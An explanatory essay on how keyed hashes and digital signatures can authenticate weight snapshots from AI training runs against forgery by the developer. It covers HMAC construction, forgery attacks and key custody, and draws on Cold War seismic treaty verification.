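# Keyed hashes for AI training records: how a secret key stops the provider from forging logged weights

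## The parties, the training records and the cryptographic tools

A keyed hash, or message authentication code (MAC), is a short value computed from data and a secret key. Someone who holds the key can recompute the value later, and a mismatch shows that the data has changed. A forger cannot compute the correct value for their own data without the key. Keyed hashes have protected network messages for decades, mostly against outsiders who tamper with them in transit. Checking AI training is harder because the likely forger is the party that keeps the records.

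Governments already set rules that depend on such records. The EU AI Act places extra duties on makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run. A 2023 US executive order also set a reporting threshold, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. The UK relies on voluntary cooperation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that all three approaches rely on developers' self-reported figures, and that none of the jurisdictions has an independent technical means of checking them.

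### The parties

Suppose a developer spends three months training a language model on several thousand chips. It has agreed to stay below a limit on total computation and to keep code for breaking into computer systems out of the training data. When the run ends, it declares that it kept both promises. The developer is the provider, the party that trains the model, runs the hardware and must account for the training. (Many papers call it the "Prover" or the "trainer".) The party that checks the account is the verifier. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes monitoring large training runs through the chips that perform them, mainly with two kinds of verifier in mind: a government that oversees companies on its own territory, and a foreign government or international body that checks compliance with a treaty. A client or a hired auditor could also be the verifier.

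Besides computation and data, Shavit says the rules might cover the settings of the run, such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, and the finished model's scores on agreed tests. The verifier's work is largely the same whatever the rule. As Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the verifier has to establish which model, data and code the provider really used, and can then run whatever tests the rule calls for. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task. Weight records can help to account for the chips the verifier knows about, but a chip without a recording mechanism leaves no record to check.

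A third role belongs to the recorder, a component that reads the weights during training, hashes them and holds the key. It must run inside the provider's data centre, where the weights are, but the provider must not be able to control it. Shavit places it in the chip's firmware, or low-level software, which either keeps a plain hash in memory that only the firmware can write to or signs the hash with the chip's private key. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) implement it as an obfuscated program that runs beside the training code and writes a chain of signed records. Their system slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19 on a model with 2.02 billion weights. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use a device outside the chips. It taps the cables between the data centre and the outside world and sends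 the verifier plain hashes of the traffic, not of the weights.

### Weights, snapshots and transcripts

A neural network computes its output from its input by means of a long list of numbers, the weights. Training normally starts from random values. At each step the software takes a batch of data, measures the model's error on it and works out the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight moved a little. In the simplest form of training the update is

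W(t+1) = W(t) − η · g(W(t), D(t))

where W(t) is the list of weights after step t, D(t) the next batch of data, g the gradient and η a small number that sets the size of the step. Every result is the starting point of the next update. The weights at step 40,000 therefore depend on the starting values, on the settings and on all the batches up to then, in their order.

Providers save full copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so that they can resume a run after a fault. Large runs produce checkpoints routinely, as *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes. The term "weight snapshot" is broader and covers any copy of the weight values at one moment, or of the part that one chip holds, whoever takes it. The largest models do not fit into the memory of a single chip, so the software splits their weights into shards of millions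 or billions of values and gives each chip one shard.

The training transcript is the provider's account of the whole run. Shavit writes it as {M, D, W}, where M is the settings, including the random seed that fixes the starting values; D is the training data in the order of use; and W is the intermediate weights. Choi and colleagues use the same three parts, with one checkpoint of the weights after each segment of the data. In re-execution, a verifier starts from one checkpoint in the transcript, trains on the data that the provider lists for the next segment, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Re-executing every run in full would take as much computation as the original training, so Choi and colleagues look for tests that need only a small fraction of it.

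Weights are useful evidence even when a rule is about data or computation, because a run's data and settings determine them almost completely. Shavit calculates that a shard could take far more than 2^1,000,000 different values even if every weight were rounded to a single bit, so other data or settings would almost certainly have produced a different shard. A provider can easily invent a false figure for total computation, since any plausible number will do. But if the verifier has an authentic shard from the middle of a run and demands a transcript that leads to it, the provider's easiest way to comply is to hand over the true transcript.

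That argument shows that an unrelated run will not happen to end at the same weights, but it is weaker against someone who starts from those weights and builds a false history backwards. The simplest false history claims that the recorded weights were the random starting point and that no training had yet taken place. To prevent this, Shavit requires the starting values to be generated from a short seed by a known procedure, which the verifier can repeat. Shavit calls it "plausible" that a second convincing transcript would be very hard to find, but leaves a proof to later work. In April 2026, Ansari still listed proofs of training among the mechanisms that need basic research and development. There is also a practical problem, because chips introduce small numerical differences that make the results of two honest repetitions of the same steps slowly diverge.

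### What the provider can do, and what it fears

The provider controls almost everything involved in training. Liu and Sharma grant their cheating trainer full user-level control of the training script, the data pipeline, the memory and the storage. Shavit also gives the provider control of the building and of the storage that holds the snapshots, along with unlimited physical access to the chips. Hardware specialists generally believe that such access is enough to defeat a chip's built-in protections. In an agreement between states, a government's laboratories may help the provider, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats such an opponent as the main threat. However, the provider cannot break sound cryptography, so it can neither guess a long random key nor find two files with the same hash.

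Shavit, like Choi and colleagues, treats the provider as a "covert adversary", one that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. Openly refusing to produce records would count against the provider, much as it would in a financial audit. The term comes from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, a paper on joint computation between parties that distrust each other. Cryptographers had mostly worked with two models of a dishonest party. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, and a malicious one may do anything. Aumann and Lindell added an intermediate model, a party that may do anything but would rather not get caught, which they thought was typical of business and diplomacy.

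Their definition quantifies this with the deterrence factor ε, a lower bound on the probability that any attempt to cheat is detected. An attempt may still succeed, but ε affects whether it is worth making. If a successful lie brings the provider a gain G and detection brings a loss L, lying is worthwhile on average only when G/L is greater than ε/(1−ε). The gain must exceed the loss when ε is one half, and must be more than nine times the loss when ε is nine tenths. A company that could lose its licence will probably stay honest at moderate values of ε. A state that expects a decisive military advantage from a secret model might not, and Shavit allows for a provider willing to spend more on a false transcript than the original training cost.

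The verifier can detect false records without checking every record. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k records at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1−p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 random checks, which detect false reporting in one record out of a thousand with 96 per cent probability. This calculation assumes that a false record fails its check. A provider that could write a new, matching record after learning which one the verifier had chosen would pass all 3,200 checks.

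### The cryptographic tools

Let W now be the file of weights at step 40,000 for a model with two billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the file is four gigabytes.

A hash function H turns a file of any length into an output of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The function is public, and the same file always gives the same output. The provider can therefore give the verifier the 32 bytes of H(W) instead of four gigabytes of weights. If it later produces a file with one weight changed, the hashes will not match.

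There are far more possible weight files than 256-bit outputs, so some different files must share a hash, and security depends on nobody being able to find them. Shavit describes the logged shard as the only input that fits its hash, but strictly, it is the only one that anyone could be expected to find. A second preimage is a different file with the same hash as a given file. A provider that has already reported H(W) would look for a harmless-looking W′ with the same hash to show in place of W. A collision is any pair of different files with the same hash. A provider could construct such a pair before the run, get one file into the log and later show whichever suits it. Trial and error on an ideal 256-bit function takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find a second preimage and about 2¹²⁸ to find a collision, because any two attempts in a collision search may match each other. Neither search is feasible,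 but a provider that produces the weight files itself can try to choose both files in a pair, so the verifier needs a function that also resists collisions. Liu and Sharma explicitly assume collision resistance.

A keyed hash takes a secret key K as a second input, and its output is called the tag. The recorder computes the tag of W under K. When the provider later produces the file, a verifier that also holds K computes the file's tag and compares it with the recorder's. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft specification from the US standards institute NIST, describe the assurance as unforgeability, meaning that whoever made the tag knew the key and made it for that specific message. Because the same key makes and checks tags, a verifier that can check the tag on W could also have made it. As Sönmez Turan and Brandão note, the assurance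 therefore does not extend to third parties.

A digital signature removes that restriction by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key for making signatures, and anyone may have the matching public key, which can only check them. If the recorder signs H(W), every treaty member can confirm that the record came from the recorder without being able to forge one.

A nonce is a value used only once to show that an answer is fresh. The verifier sends the recorder a new random number and asks for a tag computed over that number and the current weights. An earlier tag computed over the weights alone will fail the check.

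Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about the software it is running. Before relying on a tag for W, the verifier checks the chip's attestation that the approved recorder firmware was running, since the provider might otherwise run a version that logs whatever the provider chooses.

### The provider keeps the evidence

Most of the evidence has to stay with the provider. Shavit notes that a single checkpoint of the largest models may take up terabytes. The weights are also trade secrets or, between states, military secrets. The verifier therefore tends to receive hashes, while the provider keeps the files behind them. Cankaya and colleagues have the provider store everything that went into a hash for as long as the agreement requires. In *OVIG* (2026), a model's owner pays a provider for training and a committee checks the work. The provider also keeps the intermediate weights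 there, and after training it posts a commitment, a value that ties it to those weights.

A plain hash protects such an archive against later changes if the hash is stored where the provider cannot reach it, but it does not show where the file came from. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a system that produces signed inventories of training jobs, one check recomputes the hash of a model file and compares it with the hash on record. Without the signatures that the system also checks, a match would show only that the file and the record agree. Our developer could exploit this by training on the forbidden code, deleting the snapshots, producing a second set of weights from a permitted run, hashing those weights on its own machines and entering the results in the log under the original dates. When the verifier requests the file from step 40,000 and hashes it, the result matches the log, because H is public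 and the provider can compute it too.

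## How a keyed tag is computed and why it cannot be forged without the key

With a plain hash, a provider that replaces the weights W with W′ can also replace the logged hash H(W) with H(W′), so the file still matches the log. A longer or stronger hash function would not help, because the provider can compute any public function. With a keyed hash, the provider can still swap the file, but computing the new file's tag requires a key K that it does not have.

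### From a weight file to a single root

SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks. It keeps a 32-byte state, which starts as a published constant. The compression function, f, takes the current state and the next block and returns a new state. After the last block, which contains some padding and the length of the file, the state is the hash. Each call to f needs the result of the previous one, so a chip cannot split the work among its processing units. Hashing the four-gigabyte file W from step 40,000 would take about 62.5 million calls, one after another.

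Cutting the file into pieces solves this. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, do so in AFTUNE, a system that lets a client audit the fine-tuning (further training) of a model on a cloud provider's machines. AFTUNE lays each array of numbers out in a single line and divides it into m chunks of equal size. The accelerator hashes the chunks in parallel, one per thread, and an ordinary processor then hashes the list of results:

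h_k = H(chunk_k) for k = 0, 1, …, m−1

root = H(h_0 ‖ h_1 ‖ … ‖ h_(m−1))

The sign ‖ means that the pieces are joined end to end. With chunks of 4,096 weights, the size Jin and colleagues used for their largest model, W splits into 488,282 chunks of about eight kilobytes each. The chunk hashes take up 15.6 megabytes in total, and the root is 32 bytes. The total number of calls to f hardly changes, but nearly all of them can now run in parallel.

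Changing one weight changes the hash of its chunk and therefore the root. Swapping two different chunks also changes the root, because the list keeps their order. If two different files of the same length had the same root, either their lists of chunk hashes would differ but have the same hash, or the lists would match and two different chunks would have the same hash. Both cases are collisions in H, so finding two such files is as hard as finding a collision in H. The root does not depend on the shape of the arrays. Six numbers arranged as two rows of three or three rows of two give the same root, so the verifier has to know the model's layout or find it in the record.

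A hash tree lets the provider show part of a file without the rest. The recorder hashes the chunk hashes in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, remains. To show that a chunk belongs to the root, the provider supplies the chunk and the paired hash needed at each level. The verifier recomputes the path from the chunk and checks that the result matches the root. For W the path has 19 levels, so the provider sends eight kilobytes of weights and 608 bytes of hashes. With AFTUNE's flat list it would have to send all 15.6 megabytes of chunk hashes.

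In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020) puts the model's design, the training method and hashes of the training data into such a tree. For each checkpoint, the tree also holds the step number, the weights and the list of data items used before the next checkpoint. The verifier can then pick one stretch of training and ask for only the matching branches.

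Neither design uses a shared key. Berghoff requires a digital signature on the root. In AFTUNE the provider computes the hashes, sends them to the client and may sign them. The client gains confidence by re-executing sampled parts of the training, starting from a base model whose hash the provider published beforehand. A keyed tag can replace the signature in either design without changing the hashing, provided that a recorder outside the provider's control computes the tag.

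### The record and its tag

The recorder should not tag the root alone. Such a tag would show that these weights had once passed through the recorder, and the provider could attach it to any chip and any date. The tag therefore covers a record R:

R = chip identity ‖ step number ‖ time ‖ number of weights ‖ root

Each field needs a fixed length. If the recorder wrote the numbers one after another without padding, chip 1 at step 12 and chip 11 at step 2 would both begin with "112", and one tag would fit both records. With 16 bytes for the chip, 8 for each of the next three fields and 32 for the root, R is 72 bytes long.

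HMAC, the usual way to turn an ordinary hash function into a keyed one, comes from Bellare, Canetti and Krawczyk (1996), in *Keying Hash Functions for Message Authentication*. They wanted to use existing hash functions unchanged, although none of these functions has an input for a key. The same three set out the procedure for programmers a year later, as Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, an internet specification also known as RFC 2104. The formula is

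T = HMAC(K, R) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ R))

With SHA-256 and a 32-byte key K, the recorder first appends 32 zero bytes to K to get K₀, which is one block (64 bytes) long. It combines K₀ with ipad, the byte 0x36 repeated 64 times, using exclusive or (⊕), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. It puts the result in front of R and hashes the whole string to get the inner hash. It then combines K₀ with opad, the byte 0x5C repeated 64 times, in the same way, puts that result in front of the inner hash, and hashes again. The output of this second hash is the tag T.

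The two constants make two different keys out of one. They differ in four of every eight bits, and Bellare and colleagues chose them to be far apart so that the compression function would turn them into apparently unrelated starting states. (The June 1996 version of their paper gives the two bytes the other way round. A recorder built from it would produce tags that a standard verifier rejects.)

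Tagging the record takes five calls to f, while hashing the weights takes about 63 million. Two of the five depend only on the key, so the recorder can make those calls once and store the resulting states. Krawczyk and colleagues warn that these stored states need the same protection as the key, since anyone who has them can compute tags.

When a record R arrives with a tag T, and the provider later produces a weight file, the verifier's check runs as follows:

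1. Read the chip identity in R and look up the key K for that chip.
2. Compute HMAC(K, R) and compare it with T. If they differ, reject the record.
3. Cut the file into chunks, hash them, combine the hashes and compare the result with the root in R. If they differ, reject the file.
4. Compare the chip, step and time in R with the list of records that should exist.

Line 2 needs only the 104 bytes of record and tag, so the verifier can run it the day the record arrives. Line 3 needs the full four gigabytes and can wait until the verifier selects this snapshot for inspection. It can also run on the provider's premises. AFTUNE runs its checks there inside a protected area of a processor, which reports the result to the client without revealing the weights. If line 2 succeeds and line 3 fails, the record is genuine and the provider has produced the wrong file.

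As of April 2026, the official US standard for the method was still NIST's *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008). In June 2025 NIST proposed to withdraw it and move its content into the draft by Sönmez Turan and Brandão, but that draft was not yet final. The reasons are editorial. The old text lacks the block sizes for the newer SHA-3 hash functions, and NIST thinks a scheme built from a hash function belongs in a different series of publications. No known weakness in HMAC explains the change. The draft also removes SHA-1, an older hash function that NIST plans to phase out by 2030, from the list of those approved for HMAC.

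### What the hashing costs

Computing the tag takes almost no time, so most of the time goes to reading and hashing the weights. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that an ordinary processor needs several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model with SHA-256. They propose hashing the weights on the graphics processors (GPUs) that already hold them. Their work is meant for signed models and hardware attestation rather than shared keys, but the hashing would be the same.

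Jin and colleagues measured the extra training time on GPUs. They fine-tuned two language models on 2,048 samples, with and without recording:

| Model | Without recording | With recording | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 114.9 s | 128.1–146.6 s | 11–28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 s | 74.0–85.7 s | 18–36% |

AFTUNE recorded the weights every 16 steps at the lower end of the ranges and every four steps at the upper end. Hashing usually accounted for most of the extra time, because training stops while the GPU hashes. On two smaller image models, the extra time ranged from 25 to 83 per cent. The extra time also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. With AdamW, which keeps two additional numbers for every weight, the extra time for the Llama model at the middle setting rose from 21 to 33 per cent.

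These figures overstate the time needed to record weights, since AFTUNE also hashes activations and gradients, the intermediate results of the computation, at every step. An experiment with LoRA fine-tuning allows a rough estimate for the weights alone. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices, so there are hardly any new weights to hash, while the activations and gradients stay as large as before. Recording added 7.4 seconds to the Llama run with LoRA, compared with 13.3 seconds in full fine-tuning, and 10.4 seconds to the Qwen run, compared with 20.0. If the difference is due to the roughly 16 times AFTUNE hashed all the weights, each time took about 0.4 seconds for Llama's 8 billion weights and 0.6 seconds for Qwen's 14 billion, or about 20 milliseconds per gigabyte. At that speed, taking one snapshot an hour would slow training by less than 0.02%.

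This estimate rests on a few timings from a single type of GPU, and on BLAKE3, a hash function that is faster than SHA-256 on much hardware. Spoczynski and Melara claim a much faster rate of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That is hard to accept as a general figure, because they put GPU memory bandwidth at one terabyte per second or more, and at one terabyte per second just reading a gigabyte takes a millisecond.

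### The forgery game

Cryptographers define unforgeability by a game, which Bellare and colleagues set out for message authentication codes. A forger that does not know K can submit any messages it likes and receive the correct tag for each, choosing each message after seeing the earlier tags. To win, it must then produce a valid tag for a message it never submitted. The code is secure if every forger with a given amount of computing time and a given number of tags wins with at most a tiny probability ε. The definition does not restrict the method of attack, so it covers techniques that nobody has invented yet.

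In most applications this assumption is generous to the attacker, because an outsider who listens to network traffic rarely gets to choose the messages. The provider of an AI model can choose them. It decides what the chips train on, and it can load any file into their memory just before a snapshot, so the recorder will tag whatever the provider has put there.

The forger in the game also wins by tagging a meaningless message. Sönmez Turan and Brandão call this an existential forgery and distinguish it from a universal forgery, the ability to tag any message. A provider would need something closer to a universal forgery, because a tag on a random root is useless without a weight file that hashes to that root. Ruling out existential forgery is therefore a stronger guarantee than the verifier needs. The game also covers relabelling. If the recorder tagged certain weights at step 40,000, a record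 with the same root and step 39,000 is a new message and needs a new tag. Resubmitting a genuine record does not count as forgery, so the verifier must catch it by other means.

### Guessing

Anyone can guess. A tag of t bits has 2^t possible values, so a provider that tries q different tags succeeds with a probability of at most about q/2^t. For a million attempts the results are:

| Tag length | Chance of success in a million attempts |
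|---|---|
| 32 bits | about 1 in 4,300 |
| 64 bits | about 5 in 10¹⁴ |
| 128 bits | about 3 in 10³³ |

Some applications shorten the tag by keeping only its first bits. Sönmez Turan and Brandão allow tags as short as 32 bits but call for a careful risk analysis below 64, and they require a limit on failed checks for every key used with shortened tags. With 64-bit tags and an acceptable forgery probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, the verifier would have to retire the key after 2²⁴ (about 17 million) failed checks. Krawczyk and colleagues recommend at least 80 bits and at least half the length of the hash, which is 128 bits for SHA-256. There is no reason to shorten the 256-bit tags on weight records, since doing so would save only a few bytes on a file of gigabytes.

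The provider also has to submit each guess at a tag to the verifier, which can investigate any bad tag it receives. A network device usually just discards a message with a bad tag, since noise on the line may have caused the error. A provider could hardly appear compliant after submitting a thousand invalid records, let alone a million.

The provider would do better to guess the key. With one genuine record and its tag, it can privately test candidate keys on its own machines until one reproduces the tag. If it had 10,000 chips that each tested a billion keys per second, searching all 128-bit keys, the shortest that Sönmez Turan and Brandão permit, would take about 10¹⁸ years. But if the manufacturer had derived each key from a 40-bit serial number by a known rule, a single chip could try every possible key in under twenty minutes. K must therefore be long and also come from a good source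 of randomness.

### Why a forger would break the hash function

Bellare and colleagues prove that a successful forger could be turned into an attack on the underlying hash function. They start with a simpler construction with two independent keys. Let F_k be the hash function with its public starting constant replaced by a secret state k. The tag of a message x is

NMAC(x) = F_k1(F_k2(x))

The inner function compresses the message to 32 bytes, and the outer function, a single call to f, tags those 32 bytes.

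Suppose a program A forges such tags with probability ε. An attacker on the outer function can use A without knowing k1, as long as it can request the outer function's output on inputs of its choice. The attacker picks k2 itself. Whenever A submits a message x_i, the attacker computes z_i = F_k2(x_i), requests the outer tag on z_i and passes it to A. A real recorder would give A the same answers, so A still forges with probability ε. When A produces a new message x with a valid tag y, the attacker computes z = F_k2(x).

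If z differs from every z_i, then y is a valid outer tag on an input that the attacker never submitted, so the attacker has forged the outer function. If z equals some z_i, the different messages x and x_i have the same inner hash, so A has found a collision under a key it did not know. The probability of forging NMAC is therefore at most the probability of forging the outer function plus the probability of finding a collision in the secretly keyed inner function. A forger that succeeded once in a thousand attempts would break one of these two functions at least once in two thousand attempts, with the same computing time and the same number of tags.

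HMAC is the special case that derives k1 and k2 from K by applying f to K₀ ⊕ opad and to K₀ ⊕ ipad. The proof also applies to HMAC if the forger cannot tell these derived keys from independent random ones. This is an additional assumption about f, but a modest one, because the forger never sees either key.

A proof of this kind shows that HMAC adds no significant weakness of its own. It does not show that forgery is impossible, because nobody has proved that SHA-256 meets the conditions. Confidence in SHA-256 comes from the failure of many people to break it. According to Sönmez Turan and Brandão, later proofs replace the assumption about collisions with the single assumption that f with a secret key behaves like a random function, and under that assumption an attack on HMAC with SHA-256 needs around 2¹²⁸ computations.

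The best general attack that Bellare and colleagues knew also depends on a chance collision. The forger collects tags until two messages of equal length, m1 and m2, have the same tag, probably because their inner hashes match. The forger then appends the same block to both messages, requests the tag for the extended m1, and uses it for the extended m2. With a 256-bit hash, this takes about 2¹²⁸ tags under one key, and only the recorder can supply them. If 10,000 chips shared a key and each logged a snapshot every minute for three months, they would produce about 2³⁰ tags.

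### Two design errors

HMAC hashes twice. Hashing once with the key in front of the record, so that T = H(K ‖ R), would be insecure with SHA-256 because the output is the state after the last block. In a length extension attack, anyone who has T can continue the computation from that state. The provider could choose additional data s, feed it to f with the appropriate final padding, and obtain the correct tag for R ‖ p ‖ s, where p is the padding that followed R in the original computation. It would need to know the length of K but not K itself.

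A recorder might keep one growing log and, at every snapshot, tag the list of all roots so far. The provider could then take the genuine log and tag from step 40,000, stop the recorder, and add its own roots for the next 10,000 steps. The extended log would pass the tag check, though it would contain a short run of odd bytes, the padding p, which a strict program would reject and a lenient one might treat as a damaged entry. The fixed 72-byte record would also stop the attack, since any extension makes it too long. HMAC stops it whatever the format, because the outer hash hides the inner state from which the provider would have to continue. SHA-3 functions do not have this problem, because they keep a state of 1,600 bits and output at most 512 of them.

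The other error is to use a weak hash underneath a strong tag. In the scheme described above, the recorder computes the root without a key, and HMAC protects only the short record. If the provider finds two weight files with the same root, the tag for one is also valid for the other. Changing the last bit of a weight has almost no effect on a model's behaviour, so the provider can make as many variants of a forbidden model and a permitted model as it wants. It searches for a forbidden and a permitted variant with the same root, has the forbidden one in memory when the recorder takes its snapshot, and later gives the verifier the permitted one. Every line of the check succeeds, and because the tag is genuine, the attack does not count as a forgery in the game.

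With a 128-bit root, the search takes about 2⁶⁴ attempts. The 10,000 chips from the earlier example, each making a billion attempts per second, would need three weeks. Keeping full-length roots but shortening the chunk hashes to 64 bits to save space would be worse, because the provider could match the two files chunk by chunk, with about 2³² attempts for each, and finish all 488,282 chunks within minutes. Fast checksums meant for detecting accidental damage offer no protection, because the provider can construct a match with simple algebra. Using full-length SHA-256 throughout makes the search infeasible.

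Bellare and colleagues considered this arrangement, in which a keyed hash is applied to the output of a plain one, and judged it significantly weaker than their own design. The provider can search for collisions in a plain hash privately and on many machines at once. Collisions in a keyed inner hash are much harder to find, because the provider does not know the starting state and must get every example tag from the recorder. When Krawczyk and colleagues wrote about HMAC in 1997, a recent attack had shown that the hash function MD5 was vulnerable to collision searches. That would have made MD5 a poor choice for the plain root hash of a weight file, but they could still accept it inside HMAC because the inner hash there is keyed.

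A recorder could also use the key to compute an HMAC for each chunk. With eight-kilobyte chunks, this adds less than one per cent to the number of calls to f. But the thousands of GPU threads that do the hashing, on hardware in the provider's building, would then have to hold the key or states derived from it, and only a holder of the key could recompute the root from a file. It seems better to keep the key in one small component and rely on a full-length collision-resistant hash for the weights, as long as that hash remains sound.

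### The premises

The proof covers tags on messages, but the verifier wants to know about the weights during training. A valid tag is evidence about those weights only if the recorder read the ones the chip was actually using, because HMAC authenticates a decoy file just as well as the real one. The verifier also needs a list of the chips and times for which to expect records, because a provider could delete the record for step 40,000 without forging anything.

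The hash function has to stay secure for as long as anyone relies on the records. Krawczyk and colleagues point out that breaking an authentication method does not harm messages authenticated in the past, whereas breaking a cipher exposes old secrets. That is true of network traffic because the receiver checks each message on arrival. But a verifier of AI training may first see a record years after its date, and if someone has broken the function by then, the provider can forge records with old dates. The verifier can avoid most of this risk by collecting the 104 bytes of each record and tag as soon as the recorder produces them. The verifier would still depend on the provider being unable to find a different weight file that matches a root the verifier already holds.

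Finally, K and any stored states computed from it to save time must remain secret from the provider. A provider with the key can compute a valid tag for any record, without having to guess a tag, extend a hash or find a collision.

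## Who holds the key, and whom each arrangement protects

Because the shared key K both makes and checks tags, the provider cannot have it, even to confirm that the tags on its own records are correct. The verifier needs K to check tags, so it can also make a valid tag for any record.

A dishonest verifier could easily exploit this to frame an honest provider. It could fill the root field of a record with 32 random bytes, add the identity of a real chip and a date in the middle of the run, compute the tag, and ask the provider for the matching weight file. A tag on a random root is useless to a provider because nobody can find a file that hashes to that root. An honest provider that failed to produce the file would therefore look just like one that had destroyed the evidence.

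A guilty provider also benefits, because it can claim that the verifier made up a genuine record of a forbidden run, and the verifier cannot prove otherwise. Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1988), observes that two parties with the same secret "can each do anything the other can do". A judge who received K could establish only that someone with the key had made the tag.

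How much this matters depends on what the verifier wants to do with its findings. A client that catches a cloud company cheating can switch providers without persuading anyone else. A regulator may have to convince a court, and a treaty member will usually want other states on its side. Simmons explains that armies have long managed with shared keys because a commander does not expect subordinates to invent orders, and they do not expect the commander to disown real ones. In one US military protocol, both ends of a link also received matching sealed packets with a random code inside. Someone whose packet was still sealed could show that they had not known the code. A verifier could similarly keep its copy of K sealed until the end of the run. Before opening it, the verifier would give the provider a list of all the records and tags it had received. The verifier could not add to the list after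 opening the key, but it also could not detect a bad tag until then.

Other arrangements change who has the power to fabricate records:

| Arrangement | Who could fabricate a record | Who can check a record | What has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder and verifier share a key | The verifier | The verifier | The verifier's honesty; the recorder's protection of the key |
| Chip signs with its own private key | The chipmaker, if it kept the key or signs false firmware | Anyone with the public key | The chipmaker; the chip's physical protection |
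| Firmware stores a plain hash on the chip | Anyone who can write to that memory | An inspector at the chip | The firmware; the inspection |
| Protected region of a processor signs the result | The processor's maker | Anyone with the region's public key | The processor and its maker |
| Client signs the training data | The client | Anyone with the client's public key | The client's honesty about the data |
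| Each party adds its own signing device | Only all the parties together | Every party | For each party, its own device |
| Both sides watch plain hashes on an optical fibre | Neither, without the other noticing | The provider and the verifier | Each side's own equipment; the guarding of the site |

In every row of the table, a provider that broke into the hardware could also forge records. With Liu and Sharma's obfuscated program, a provider could do so by breaking the software's obfuscation.

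### Seismic stations on Soviet soil

The arrangement with several signing devices comes from arms control. In the early 1970s Sandia National Laboratories, the US weapons laboratory where Simmons worked, was designing seismic stations to stand on Soviet soil and check Soviet compliance with a proposed ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union, as the host, would control each station's surroundings much as an AI provider controls its data centre. The United States, as the monitor, feared that the host would replace the trace of an explosion with data that showed none. The host feared that the stations would transmit more than seismic readings, so it would not accept encrypted messages.

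In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues, Stewart and Stokes, found a compromise. The station would send its readings unencrypted, followed by a short authenticator computed from the whole message with a secret key, which would now be called a message authentication code. The host could read the data as they left, but the authenticator looked like random bits and might have been a coded message. The monitor would therefore hand over the key afterwards so that the host could recompute the authenticators and check that they matched. To pass off a coded message as an authenticator, the monitor would have had to find a key that produced exactly those bits from the readings, which was as hard as the forgery it trusted the host to be unable to carry out.

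A fresh key for each block of data could shorten the host's wait to little more than the delay of a satellite link. As Simmons acknowledges, the host still carried more of the risk during each wait. A hidden message would already have been sent by the time the host discovered it.

The same method would work for weight records. The recorder could use a new key each day, and the verifier could release the old key once it had all of that day's records and tags. The provider would then recompute every tag to check it. The provider could also use the old key to forge records for that day, but the verifier would no longer accept them. This would reassure the provider, but it wouldn't help a judge, because both sides could now make the tags.

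Public-key cryptography, openly published a few years later, removed the wait. In Sandia's revised design, the package in the borehole held a private key and would erase it if anyone tampered with the package. The host had the public key, so it could buffer each message and check it before letting it leave. Campbell, Craft and Snyder (1997), also at Sandia, describe this as the step that let the host check an authenticator without being able to produce one.

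It did not settle disputes, because the United States kept a copy of the private key. Simmons points out that the Soviet Union could still dismiss an incriminating record as an American invention. This would matter a great deal at the United Nations, but hardly at all if the United States meant to act alone, as it did in 1962 when it resumed atmospheric tests after the Soviet Union had broken a moratorium. A signature protects the monitored party from fabricated records only if the verifier has never had the private key.

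Sandia considered having the host, the monitor and a third party each contribute part of a single key, so that none of them would know the whole. According to Simmons, the idea failed because of practical questions about trusting the equipment, presumably because some device would have to combine the parts. In the final design, each party built its own device, kept its own private key and gave everyone the public key, and the data passed through all the devices in turn. Simmons (1988) writes in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* that each participant had to trust only the part it had contributed, and that only a conspiracy of all the parties could produce an undetectable forgery.

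The series also considered a host that published its own private key to disown its past data. The other parties' keys would still authenticate the data. If the host and the third party conspired against the monitor, the monitor would still know which messages were genuine but could no longer convince outsiders.

A weight recorder could use the same design. The provider, the verifier and a neutral body would each supply a small device that signs the 72-byte record. Three 64-byte signatures would bring the total to 264 bytes. But the devices would sign whatever root they received, so the parties would still have to agree on a component that reads and hashes the weights. Simmons avoided the corresponding problem for seismic data by assuming that a sound measuring system already existed. For AI chips, building that system is probably harder than building the signing devices.

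Sandia later built public-key hardware for treaty data, including a module that *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992) describes as useful for agreements between two or more states. Draelos's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommends public keys for the worldwide network that monitors the test-ban treaty because many states take part. Shared keys remained in use. The "Red Box", described in *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014), combines secret and public keys so that the host can review sensor data, and redact them if necessary, without the monitor losing confidence in the rest.

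### Hidden messages in tags and signatures

An AI provider has at least as much reason as the Soviet host to worry about what the recorder sends, since the recorder reads the weights. A 256-bit tag looks like random bits to anyone without the key, so a dishonest recorder could send 32 bytes of encrypted weights in its place. If each of 10,000 chips sent one record an hour for 90 days, the tags could carry about 690 megabytes, or a sixth of the four-gigabyte file W.

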